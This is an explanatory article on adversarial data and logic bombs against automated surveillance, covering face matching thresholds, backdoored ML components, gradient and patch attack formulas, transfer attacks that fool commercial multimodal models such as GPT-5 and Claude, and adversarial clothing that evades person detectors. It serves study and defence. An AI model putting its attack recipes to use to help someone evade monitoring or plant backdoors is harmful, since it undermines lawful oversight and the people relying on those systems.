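# Adversarial data and logic bombs against automated surveillance

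## What is being attacked, and what counts as a logic bomb?

Automated surveillance is monitoring in which software does the first round of review. Such software finds people in video, matches faces, reads licence plates, compares pictures with lists of banned images and screens text. Each of these systems relies on a classifier, a program (usually a trained neural network) that assigns an input to a category or gives it a score. Adversarial data is any input, training example or database entry crafted to make a classifier fail. A logic bomb is hidden behaviour planted in a system that stays dormant until a set condition occurs. The two are distinct, but a crafted input can be the condition that triggers a logic bomb. A surprising failure does not prove that anyone planted it.

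Live face recognition by the British police is a convenient running example because the forces publish their procedures. According to a briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology, police cameras scanned 4.6 million faces in England and Wales in 2024, and 13 of the 43 forces there were using the technology by March 2026.

### From the lens to the officer

The Metropolitan Police planned to put cameras on lampposts across London's West End and Soho by the end of 2026, with officers monitoring them remotely, Computer Weekly reported. When a man walks towards one of these cameras, it might capture him among a dozen other people in a series of video frames.

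Facial recognition depends heavily on image quality. Current systems typically need between 20 and 100 pixels between the centres of a person's eyes, according to British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), and a typical two-megapixel camera can cover three or four people side by side at most. Strong sunlight, a lowered head or a taller person in front can spoil the image before a classifier processes it.

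The first program in the chain searches each frame for faces (in other systems, for whole bodies) and draws a box round each one. A tracker then links the boxes from frame to frame, so that thirty pictures of the same man count as one passer-by. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) argue in their research review, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, that tests which score the detector frame by frame are a poor guide to what happens in such a chain. A pattern that hides somebody in one frame achieves little if the tracker recovers the same person in the next. But an attack that leaves every box in place and swaps two people's identities in the tracker may do lasting damage, and a frame-by-frame test would miss it.

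For each face image of good enough quality, the software computes a template, a list of numbers that describes the face. It compares this with templates made from the photographs on a watchlist and gives each comparison a similarity score. The Metropolitan Police assemble their watchlist less than 24 hours before a deployment and delete it straight afterwards. If the best score exceeds a set threshold, the system alerts an operator and shows them the two pictures. British Transport Police officers then decide whether to approach the person, and the force forbids them to act on an alert alone. On the street, all of this has to happen before the person has walked too far away. When the Metropolitan Police search stored footage, they also have a human check every match.

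An officer can look at a false match and dismiss it, but human review can't catch missed matches because the system never shows them to the officer.

*Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) defines a classifier as a function C that takes a list of features x and returns one of K categories. Often it computes a score for every category and returns the one with the highest score. The function divides the possible inputs into regions separated by boundaries. An attack on a finished classifier moves an input across a boundary while a person would still put it in its original category. The face detector in this chain clearly fits the definition, with "face" and "not face" as its categories. The matcher fits less obviously, because its categories are the people on today's list plus "nobody", so whoever edits the list changes the classifier without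 changing the neural network.

### Plates, pictures and text

A licence plate reader also begins with a camera and a detector, but it then converts the image of the plate into a string of characters and looks that string up in a list. Plate strings usually either match or don't, whereas faces resemble each other by degrees. A single misread character can make the reader mistake one car for another that really exists.

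An image scanner that an online service uses to detect banned pictures computes a perceptual hash, a short code designed so that similar pictures get similar codes, and compares it with the codes of known banned images. (An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if even one pixel changes.) Suppose the codes are 64 bits long and the operator treats two pictures as the same if their codes differ in at most eight places. A slightly cropped copy of a banned photograph might differ in three and be flagged, while an unrelated holiday photo might differ in thirty. Engineers call a match between two different pictures a collision. The comparison may take place on a company's servers or, in client-side scanning, on the user's own device before the content is encrypted and sent. In either case the attacker controls every pixel, because there is no camera and so no lens, weather or viewing angle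 to alter the image.

Attackers have the same advantage against text monitors, but text is harder to alter. A word cannot be changed by one per cent, as a pixel's brightness can, and the altered message still has to mean what its sender wanted. Miller and colleagues recount that early attackers of spam filters got round this by leaving the message alone and adding words that are common in legitimate mail.

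### The threshold and the two errors

The system gives each input x a score s(x) and flags the input if the score is above a threshold t. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. The false negative rate is the share of inputs that it should flag but misses. Raising t can only lower the false positive rate and raise the false negative rate, so no threshold eliminates both kinds of error unless the scores of the two groups never overlap.

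For *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), Britain's National Physical Laboratory used video from 2022 in which 401 recruits, a mix of extras and police cadets, walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff about ten times each. The laboratory ran the video against a list of 180,000 faces, once with the recruits on the list and once without.

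| Threshold | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 6.2% | 1.20% |
| 50 | 8.3% | 0.52% |
| 55 | 10.7% | 0.17% |
| 60 | 13.3% | 0.05% |
| 63 | 16.9% | none observed |

So out of 1,000 walks by people on the list, moving the threshold from 45 to 63 raises the misses from 62 to 169. Out of 1,000 walks by people who are not on it, the same move cuts the false alerts from 12 to zero. That zero deserves some caution. The recruits made just under 4,000 walks, and a true rate of one in 2,000 would still produce a clean sheet about one time in seven. (The scale is also particular to the product. POST describes police systems with a threshold of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the two numbers have nothing to do with each other.)

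A longer list also produces more false alerts, since each extra face is another possible lookalike. The National Physical Laboratory expects false alerts to fall in proportion as the list shrinks. At threshold 55, the rate would be about one in 5,700 passers-by for a list of 18,000 faces and one in 57,000 for a list of 1,800. The share of listed people found stays at about 89 per cent. Errors also varied between groups. At threshold 45, with the full list, the false positive rate was 5.02 per cent for black women and zero for white women. At 55 there were only seven false alerts, from three people, too few to show whether a difference remained.

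The first column of errors matters most for judging attacks. At a setting of 55, which some police deployments have used, this system missed about one listed person in ten when nobody was trying to fool it. Results also varied by day and place, and the system found 84 per cent of listed people on one day in Oxford Street and 93 per cent on another at Piccadilly Circus. The laboratory told its recruits not to look down at their phones as they approached, and it did not test deliberate avoidance. An experiment in which a special hat defeats a camera therefore means little unless someone also reports how often the camera fails with an ordinary hat.

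An operator who raises the threshold t to spare innocent passers-by also makes evasion easier, because a person on the list then needs a smaller reduction in their score to fall below t. The higher threshold does make it harder for an attacker to cause a false alarm, since they have to lift a score further to exceed it.

A successful evasion leaves no trace in the alert log, so nobody sees the misses outside a test. According to POST, the Metropolitan Police's cameras produced 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were correct. The force scanned more than three million faces to produce them, and the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that none of the ten errors led to an arrest. These figures measure only false alarms. To measure the rate of misses, a force has to send known people past the camera and count how many it fails to flag, which is why British Transport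 Police keep a separate "blue watchlist" of staff.

### Three things that look like a logic bomb

In ordinary software, a logic bomb is code hidden in a program that does harm when a condition is met, such as a date arriving or the programmer's name disappearing from the payroll. The code must be secret, so a trial program that stops working after thirty days doesn't count, because the seller has told the buyer about the limit. Surveillance agencies have been targets of this kind of logic bomb. In 2009, a data analyst who had just lost a job at the US Transportation Security Administration entered the building after hours and loaded one onto a server that held data from the US Marshals. Security cameras recorded the visit, and a court later sentenced the analyst to two years in prison.

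Zhang, Ji and Wang (2017), in *Modular Learning Component Attacks*, applied the term to machine learning. They started from the premise that developers rarely build a classifier from scratch. Instead, developers download a ready-made component g, which turns raw input into features, and add their own classifier f, so the finished system computes f(g(x)). Of 27,123 active machine-learning projects the researchers counted on GitHub, 3,738 used at least one of seven popular components. In the attack, someone replaces g with a doctored version g′ that makes the system assign a chosen input x* to a chosen category y*, for example classifying an intruder's face as "grant access". For every other input, f(g′(x)) should match f(g(x)) as closely as possible, and the numbers inside g′ should hardly differ from those in g. Zhang and colleagues call the pair (x*, y*) the logic bomb. Their attacker knows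 nothing about f or how the developer will train it, and has only some of the developer's training data. They tested the attack on two medical systems.

The analogy is fair, except that the condition is harder for defenders to find in a neural network. An inspector can, in principle, read the condition in a program's source code, but in a network it is spread across a great many numbers, none of which looks unusual on its own. Later researchers have mostly studied a more flexible version, the backdoor, in which the model has learned to err whenever a trigger (the input feature that sets off the hidden behaviour) is present and to behave normally otherwise. A backdoor can go off for anyone who carries the trigger, whereas Zhang's bomb goes off for one particular input.

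Two attacks on face recognition that use glasses show why these cases should be kept separate. In an early physical attack, researchers printed spectacle frames with a pattern that made the system overlook the wearer or mistake the wearer for someone else. Nobody had tampered with the model, and the frames exploited a weakness left by its training. Miller and colleagues give glasses as an example of a backdoor trigger. An attacker adds falsely labelled pictures of people in glasses to the training data, and the finished model then assigns anyone in such glasses to the category the attacker chose. The two attacks look the same on the street, but the first calls for a more robust model, while after the second the operator needs to find out who supplied the data and can use a clean copy of the same model.

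The trigger may instead belong to the software around the classifier, a third possibility, and may even be documented. British Transport Police warn that a system set to process too many faces at once may skip frames to catch up and miss alerts as a result. A dense crowd could therefore disable part of the surveillance, and people could form one on purpose. A file that crashes the program that opens it would be another example. From outside, such a feature behaves much like a logic bomb because the system fails only when a certain condition holds, but nobody hid it there to do harm. In the strict sense, a logic bomb must be planted and concealed, whether in the model or in the code around it. The looser usage is tempting and probably unavoidable, though it suggests sabotage when the cause may only be rushed engineering.

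### Sorting the attacks

An attack on a street camera system can make it miss someone, mistake someone for another person, raise a false alarm, or stop working. The field's standard reference, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), uses broader categories. Integrity attacks make a system produce the wrong outputs, availability attacks keep people from getting timely use of it, and privacy attacks extract information about the model or its training data. Misses, wrong identities and false alarms are all integrity violations, and a stoppage is an availability breakdown. However, enough false alarms will occupy every officer on duty and make the system effectively unavailable, a danger that Dela Cruz and colleagues raise about attacks that fill a scene with "ghost" objects. Privacy attacks matter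 here mainly as preparation, because an attacker can test other attacks on a stolen copy of the model.

A second way to sort attacks is by when they happen. The NIST taxonomy has two stages, training and deployment. Attacks on training are called poisoning. The attacker plants crafted items among the examples the model learns from, or alters the model itself. The typical attack at deployment is evasion with an adversarial example, an input altered so that a trained classifier gets it wrong. If the alteration is a printed pattern confined to one area, such as a panel on a shirt, researchers call it an adversarial patch. Backdoors involve both stages, since the attacker plants the trigger first and shows it to the camera later. For surveillance, it makes sense to add the reference database as a third target. A false entry in a watchlist or a list of banned-image codes immediately changes what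 the system looks for, even though the list is neither training data nor input from the camera or upload being checked. Deleting a watchlist after each police operation limits the damage, unless the next list draws on an archive that still holds the same bad photograph.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture, and black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most submit inputs and observe the answers. Grey-box attacks lie between. An adaptive attack is one whose designer also knows the defence and aims to beat it. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to find an input that fools the model, but they assume that the attacker can see the model's answers. A pedestrian passing a street camera gets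 no score or label, and learns at most whether an officer comes over. The realistic option for such a person is transfer, which means building the attack on a substitute model and hoping that it also works on the real one.

How well secrecy protects the operator is disputed. Miller and colleagues accept that security by obscurity is unreliable and that an attacker may well know the classifier completely, but they find it less plausible that the attacker also knows every detector running alongside it.

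### Who attacks

The largest group probably consists of people who would rather not be on camera, and most of them don't need machine learning because they can cover their faces. Privacy campaigners point out that this is generally lawful in Britain unless the police have imposed a special order against disguises. Protesters and pranksters, by contrast, want people to notice the failure, so false alarms and stoppages suit them better than a missed detection that nobody notices.

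The best-counted evidence comes from criminals' attempts to fool identity checks rather than street cameras. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, an American company that verified claimants for several state workforce agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or presented deepfakes and pictures of others to claim pandemic unemployment money. Prosecutors later described a man in New Jersey who used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service, as part of a 2.5-million-dollar fraud.

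Insiders and suppliers are fewer but much better placed, because they can reach the training data, the database and the code. The dismissed analyst of 2009 needed only a way into the building. A Siemens contractor who pleaded guilty in 2019 had designed software to fail after a certain time so that the company would pay for repairs, and nobody noticed for two years. Miller and colleagues list intelligence services among the likely adversaries, alongside hackers and criminal organisations. Such services can in principle get the same access as a supplier and leave a trigger unused for a long time.

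Most known cases use crude methods. Researchers found 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of computing an optimal perturbation. Subtler attacks may exist, but neither the researchers' count nor ID.me's would include an attack that a classifier accepted with full confidence. The researchers searched only samples marked as uncertain, and ID.me counted only the attempts it had caught.

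## Why can a small crafted change overturn a classifier's decision?

The attackers who cropped and blurred their phishing pages removed information that the detector needed, whereas a computed perturbation leaves nearly all the information in place. A person may not notice that the picture has been altered, but the classifier still changes its answer. For the simplest kind of classifier, a sum that can be done by hand shows why.

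### Ten thousand small pushes

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so its score is w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most ε and wants the lowest possible score. The attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one, each by the full ε. All the changes then push the score the same way, and it falls by

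ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

A greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Suppose every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and each pixel can change by at most ε = 0.02, about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. No single pixel can then move the score by more than 0.0002, but together they can lower it by 0.02 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 2. Many classifiers turn a score s into a confidence with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so a score of 1.2 might mean 77 per cent confidence that the picture shows a face. The attack lowers that score to −0.8 and the confidence to 31 per cent.

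Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.02, the changes mostly cancel. The score typically moves by 0.02 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.02, which shifts the confidence by less than half a percentage point. The crafted change is therefore a hundred times as effective as the noise. That ratio is the square root of the number of pixels, so it grows as pictures get bigger. This is why a classifier can cope with a grainy camera and still be fooled by a crafted change no larger than the grain.

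Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tested this argument early in the field's history, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They altered the images given to a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent. Each pixel could change by up to a quarter of the full brightness range, far more than in the example above, but the digits were almost pure black and white and people could still read them.

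### Following the gradient

In a neural network, the gradient takes the place of w. It lists, for each pixel in a picture, how fast the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The gradient has to be calculated separately for each picture because no single list of weights applies to them all.

Developers already use gradients to train networks. They define a cost J(θ, x, y), which is high when a network with internal weights θ gives a poor answer for an input x whose correct label is y, and they adjust θ to bring the cost down. An attacker leaves θ alone and adjusts the picture to push the cost up. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in one step, the fast gradient sign method:

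x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the picture, and "sign" keeps only the plus or minus for each pixel. On a more elaborate network for handwritten digits, this one step caused errors on 89.4 per cent of the test images, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6 per cent.

A single step relies on the gradient at the starting point remaining a good guide all the way out to ε. The iterated version, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

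xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Π keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. To get a particular wrong answer, the attacker replaces y with that answer and subtracts the step instead of adding it. The attack also works without labels. Against a face matcher, which compares lists of numbers called templates, the attacker can move the altered picture's template away from the original one or towards somebody else's.

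The networks tested in 2014 were tiny by present standards, but a newer model has shown the same weakness. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) attacked a small version of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model that developers use as the base for many other systems. The iterated attack changed no pixel by more than 3 brightness steps out of 255, yet it cut the model's classification accuracy from 94.89 per cent to zero. They also attacked image retrieval, in which the model finds matching pictures by comparing feature lists, much as a face matcher does. The retrieval score fell from 84 per cent to under 1 per cent.

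Some recent models fail less completely. When Belousov and colleagues used the iterated attack on PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about pictures, its accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell only from 96 to 82 per cent. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) compares two other open models, LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision, and finds that they too differ in how they lose accuracy under attack. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) covers 36 vision models and finds that scale helps a little. Ten times more training data cut the attackers' success by 3.2 per cent on average, and a model ten times larger cut it by 13.4 per cent. However, those tests used random noise, masks and changes of style, none of which follows the gradient, so they may make the larger models look more robust than they are.

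### Competing explanations

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this vulnerability to linearity. Engineers build networks largely from linear or nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train, so the hand calculation applies to them with little change. The success of one-step attacks is decent evidence for this view, since the step is calculated as if the network were linear.

The linear assumption can be tested, because many networks consist of a huge number of exactly linear pieces joined at their edges. If the assumption were strictly true, a picture and its adversarial version would lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) shows that they lie on different pieces, and that the path between them crosses more edges than a path in a random direction. The strict version is therefore false, but a looser version, in which the score keeps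 falling along the path but not at a constant rate, could still be true and is probably enough for the attack to work.

Other researchers point to the sheer number of inputs. In a space with very many dimensions, most of the volume of a large region lies close to its boundary, so most pictures should be a short step from another category. One theorem makes this precise for pictures with n inputs between 0 and 1. Let γ be the mean squared change that the attacker may make per input. Then the chance that a classifier gets a picture of a given class wrong, or that an attacker can make it do so, is at least

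1 − U · e^(−πnγ) / (2π√(nγ)),

where U is the greatest density that the class reaches anywhere in the space of possible pictures. (The theorem requires the classifier to assign less than half the space to that class.) If U stays bounded while n grows, the chance approaches certainty for any classifier whatever.

Real photographs don't meet that condition. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found that pictures of one class cluster in a tiny part of the space, and more tightly as the resolution rises. U then grows exponentially and the guaranteed minimum falls below zero, so it no longer guarantees anything.

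The predicted effect appeared anyway when the team trained 192 networks on three collections of pictures at four resolutions and attacked them all. As resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels a side, the mean squared change needed for 90 per cent success fell about sixfold for one collection and more than twentyfold for another, even against the most robust network at each resolution. (The number of pixels grew 39-fold, so the change summed over the whole picture rose, but the change in each pixel, which is what a viewer would notice, fell.) Forcing a chosen wrong answer took only a modestly larger change than forcing any wrong answer. So higher resolution is no protection, and the theorem doesn't explain why. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, treats the geometry as a warning and adds that a robust classifier may exist but be very hard for a training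 algorithm to find.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how many dimensions a network's categories span. They adjusted random noise until a network classified it as, say, a cat with more than 90 per cent confidence, and repeated this many times. The results still looked like noise to a person, and they varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions of a small colour picture, whereas real photographs of a class vary in only about 10 to 20. A "cat" category that extends in nearly every dimension passes close to every picture, so a small change can move a picture of a dog into it. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attack better had categories with fewer dimensions, down to about 250.

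The measurement looks partly circular. If a slight adjustment makes the classifier label any noise image a cat, the images collected this way will be about as varied as the noise they came from. The finding may therefore describe the weakness more than it explains it.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces the effect to the data. Pictures may contain faint patterns that correlate with "cat" or "truck" but that people never notice. Ordinary training favours any pattern that predicts the label, so the network comes to depend on these too, and an attacker only has to alter them to change the decision.

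The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten categories. For each training picture, the researchers chose a category at random, altered the picture slightly so that an ordinary network put it in that category, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the new collection looked mislabelled. A new network trained on it scored 63.3 per cent on normal, correctly labelled photographs, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent for normal training. In a harder version, every picture of one category got the same wrong label, so that the visible content misled the network, and it still scored 43.7 per cent. The slight alterations must therefore have contained real information about the categories.

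Researchers dispute how much these hidden patterns explain. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that if the patterns were as useful as ordinary ones, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes a class of "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of weights and use no pattern in the data. Ilyas and colleagues had already accepted that there could be other causes.

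A more recent proposal concerns how networks store what they learn. A network often represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. A small change to one concept therefore disturbs others. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) calculated the best attack on small artificial networks from these overlaps alone, and found that the iterated attack produced almost the same perturbation (a cosine similarity of at least 0.92, where 1 means the same direction). They say that overlap is enough to cause the weakness, though other things can cause it too.

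These accounts are mostly compatible, and the truth is probably a mixture of them. The relabelling experiment seems the hardest to explain away. It is also the most worrying for anyone running a surveillance system, because it means that an attacker can alter some of the patterns that make the classifier accurate.

### Getting past the camera

In the attacks described so far, the attacker sets every number the classifier receives, as someone uploading a picture to an image scanner can. A person walking past a camera on a lamppost controls only how physical surfaces look. The printer, distance, angle, light and camera all alter the pattern before it reaches the classifier, so a perturbation of two per cent will rarely survive.

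An adversarial patch, such as a printed pattern on a shirt, is confined to one area but doesn't have to be invisible, so it can change the pixels there as much as the ink allows. In the linear example, a patch that covers 400 of the 10,000 pixels and shifts each of them by 0.5 lowers the score by 400 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 2, as much as the invisible change did across the whole picture.

The harder problem is to find one pattern that works in every view. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced the method that most later work on physical attacks has used, expectation over transformation. They looked for the altered object x′ that maximises an average over simulated views:

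E [ log P(c | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ], with t drawn at random from T

T is the range of conditions the attacker expects, and t is one draw from it, such as a particular rotation, distance and brightness. P is the probability the classifier gives to the chosen wrong category c in that view. The function d measures how different the altered object looks from the original x, and λ sets how heavily that difference counts. At each step the program draws fresh views, calculates the gradient back through each simulated view to the pattern, and moves the pattern in the average direction, so a change that helps from one angle but hurts from the others cancels out.

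Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball, both altered to fool a classifier, and photographed each 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and mislabelled it as something else in 16. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59 and correctly identified it in 10. Two objects is a small sample, and the team had full access to the classifier, which was a standard one at the time. In simulation, they tested 200 combinations of object and target label. The attack succeeded 83.4 per cent of the time on average, but failed badly for some combinations. An alteration generally has to be more visible to work across a wider range of conditions.

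Averaging over views also helps attacks on digital files survive JPEG compression. When Belousov and colleagues attacked DINOv2 with the plain iterated method, compressing the attacked pictures restored accuracy from zero to 53 per cent. When the attack was averaged over randomly transformed copies, the same compression restored accuracy to only 3 per cent.

To hide a person from a detector, a designer typically looks for the patch p that minimises a sum of three terms:

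E [ s(t(x, p)) ] + a · TV(p) + b · NP(p)

The first term is the detector's average score for "person" over the simulated views of a scene x that contains the patch. The numbers a and b weight the other two terms. TV (total variation) is the smoothness term, which adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. In *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026) used it on a printed border for number plates, reasoning that patterns without abrupt colour changes print more accurately and that the penalty steers the search towards larger structures. Larger structures should also show up better at a distance, where the camera blends neighbouring points.

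NP, the printability term, measures how far each pixel is from the nearest colour the printer can produce. Including it stops the pattern from depending on shades that will come out differently on paper or cloth. Some designers leave it out and simulate the printer instead. Athalye and colleagues treated errors in the printed colours as one more random transformation. Kalidasu and Ganapathy darkened their border at random during the search and warped it to fit the camera angle in each training photograph. Clothing is harder to simulate than a number plate or a plastic turtle because it folds and stretches.

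### Attacking without the model

Each of these methods needs the gradient and therefore the model. An attacker without the model can build the attack on a substitute, or surrogate, and rely on it transferring to the target. The idea of shared hidden patterns suggests why this often works, since two networks trained on similar pictures will tend to pick up similar patterns. If the weakness were peculiar to one network's weights, we would not expect to find it in another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on relabelled pictures made with one original network. Attacks built on the original most often fooled the kinds that had learned most from those pictures. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial networks, transfer rose from 5 to 98 per cent as the networks' internal overlaps became more alike.

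Attackers therefore try to avoid exploiting the quirks of any single surrogate by using several at once. They look for the change δ, within the usual limit ε, that minimises

D(f₁(x + δ), f₁(z)) + … + D(f_M(x + δ), f_M(z)),

where z is a picture of whatever the attacker wants the target model to report, f₁ to f_M are the features that M surrogates compute, and D measures the distance between two sets of features. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) gives an idea of the gain. Attacks built on one surrogate succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o 13 or 16 per cent of the time, depending on the surrogate. With two the rate was 41 per cent, and with four it was 45. The loss in transfer was plain too. An attack that worked 82 per cent of the time on its reference image encoder, the component that turns a picture into features, managed between 39 and 52 per cent on three others.

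Large commercial models are still vulnerable to small crafted changes. In one demonstration from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), the ordinary browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), Jia, Qin and colleagues steered commercial models towards describing a picture of the attackers' choice, without access to the models' internals. They varied the brightness and colour balance during the search so that the perturbation would depend less on the particular surrogate models. Newer versions aren't reliably more resistant. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports 69.2 per cent success on Claude 4.6 and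 76.5 per cent on Claude 4.7.

Those rates depend heavily on what counts as success. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) includes a strict count, in which the model's description has to match the intended one almost completely. By that count, the best attack succeeded between 3 and 15 per cent of the time against models from the same three companies. It is therefore fairly easy to push a model's answer towards the target but much harder to make it match. For surveillance, this should make a missed detection easier to arrange than a convincing impersonation. These tests also used chat models and digital files. To fool an unknown street camera, a pattern has to work both after being filmed and on a different model, and it will lose some reliability at each stage.

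An attacker who can see the target's answers has another option, which is to search by trial and error. If the system returns a score s, two queries reveal the slope along any direction u:

(s(x + hu) − s(x − hu)) / 2h, for a small h.

Estimating the gradient one pixel at a time would take 20,000 queries for the small picture in the linear example, so practical methods change many pixels together and need far fewer. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a software library for testing models, included such an estimator. Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes and keeps the ones that help, and *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) applies it to a vision model that controls a robot. The attacker can also record the target's outputs for many queries and train a surrogate on them, although Miller and colleagues argue that an operator can detect such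 probing.

A service that blocks uploads shows the attacker at least whether each attempt got through. A street camera gives no such feedback, but this protects its operator less if the attacker can buy or download the software, run the whole search at home, and print only the pattern that worked. The plate reader that Kalidasu and Ganapathy attacked, for example, is open source.

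## How well do printed patterns hide people and cars from cameras?

A person detector is often the first program in a video surveillance system, so a pattern that hides someone from it may stop the later programs from running. In 2019, researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium printed such a pattern on cardboard, and a detector could miss a person who held the board in front of their body. Another team put a pattern on a T-shirt the same year, and modelled how the print would warp as the cloth wrinkled with the wearer's movements. The shirt evaded the detector 63 per cent of the time in 10 test videos, according to Quartz's *Anti-surveillance t-shirts don't fool security cameras*.

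A single patch works only while it faces the camera. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) replaced the patch with a pattern that repeats across the whole cloth, so a camera sees some of it from any side. T-shirts, skirts and dresses they made from the cloth fooled detectors from several directions.

### A whole outfit on a whole walk

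Most of these designs were made to fool a detector in single frames. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (Zhou, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a printed shirt, trousers and hat meant to hide the wearer throughout a walk. A program simulated a walking man, the way cloth of different weights would hang and fold on him, and cameras all around him. It then adjusted the print to lower the confidence of YOLOv3, a detector from 2018, concentrating on the frames where he was easiest to detect.

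The team counted a frame as evaded if the detector's confidence was below 0.3 or its box hardly overlapped the person, and a clip as evaded only if the detector failed in every frame. In 432 simulated clips, the outfit evaded the detector in 94.7 per cent of frames and throughout 73.6 per cent of clips. The team then printed and sewed the clothes and filmed them indoors and outdoors. The camera was 2.5 to 3 metres up and, at the start of each clip, 3 metres from the wearer.

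| Outfit filmed | Frames evaded | Clips with no detection at all |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 86.2% | 39.6% |
| Full design without the hat | 61.7% | 12.5% |
| Print optimised one frame at a time | 71.3% | 4.2% |
| Print designed without simulated cloth | 56.6% | 2.1% |

Each row is based on 48 clips of about three seconds each, so 39.6 per cent is 19 clips and 2.1 per cent is one. The print that the team optimised frame by frame evaded detection in 71 per cent of frames, but it hid its wearer throughout only two clips.

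The full outfit also worked against detectors that the team hadn't designed it for. It evaded detection in 84.1 per cent of frames against YOLOv8, 80.9 per cent against YOLOX, 69.6 per cent against SSD and 62.8 per cent against Deformable DETR, which has a quite different internal design.

Zhou and colleagues don't state how many people wore the clothes. Small or unreported samples are an old weakness in this field. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020) lists seven earlier studies of patches, hats, shirts and glasses. Six tested between one and ten people, and one gave no number. In a passage quoted by VentureBeat (2020), the paper adds that clothing tests rarely varied the wearers' height and weight or the way they wore the garment. These differences could matter a good deal, because a print looks different to the camera when it stretches over a large chest or is half covered by an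 open jacket.

### What a tracker does with a gap

The detector found the wearer at some point in the other 29 clips. The averages imply that it found the wearer in about 23 per cent of the frames in those clips, or roughly 40 frames in three seconds. How a surveillance system uses those 40 frames depends on its tracker.

A tracker keeps a numbered record for each person in view. In every new frame, it predicts where each person should be and looks for a detection box near that spot. Many trackers also compare clothing and build. If no box fits, the tracker usually keeps the record open for perhaps a second and resumes it under the same number if a matching box appears. In video shot at 60 frames a second, a person who goes undetected for one frame will therefore usually keep the same number.

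Trackers can also help the wearer, because many don't start a record of a person until the detector has found them in several consecutive frames. Forty scattered detections might never start a record, while forty in a row would give the system a clear view for two-thirds of a second. Zhou and colleagues tested detectors alone, so which of these would happen on a real street can't be determined from their figures.

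Some attacks target the tracker itself. In an identity switch, two people cross in front of the camera and the tracker swaps their numbers, so each person's record continues with the other's movements. If officers were following number 17 because of a face match, they would now be following a stranger, possibly for as long as the stranger stayed in view.

A ghost object is a detection box drawn where there is no object. If the tracker includes it in a track, the ghost can last for many frames as a false trajectory, which inflates a crowd count. Dela Cruz and colleagues want tests to measure whether each identity the tracker assigns stays with the right person over time.

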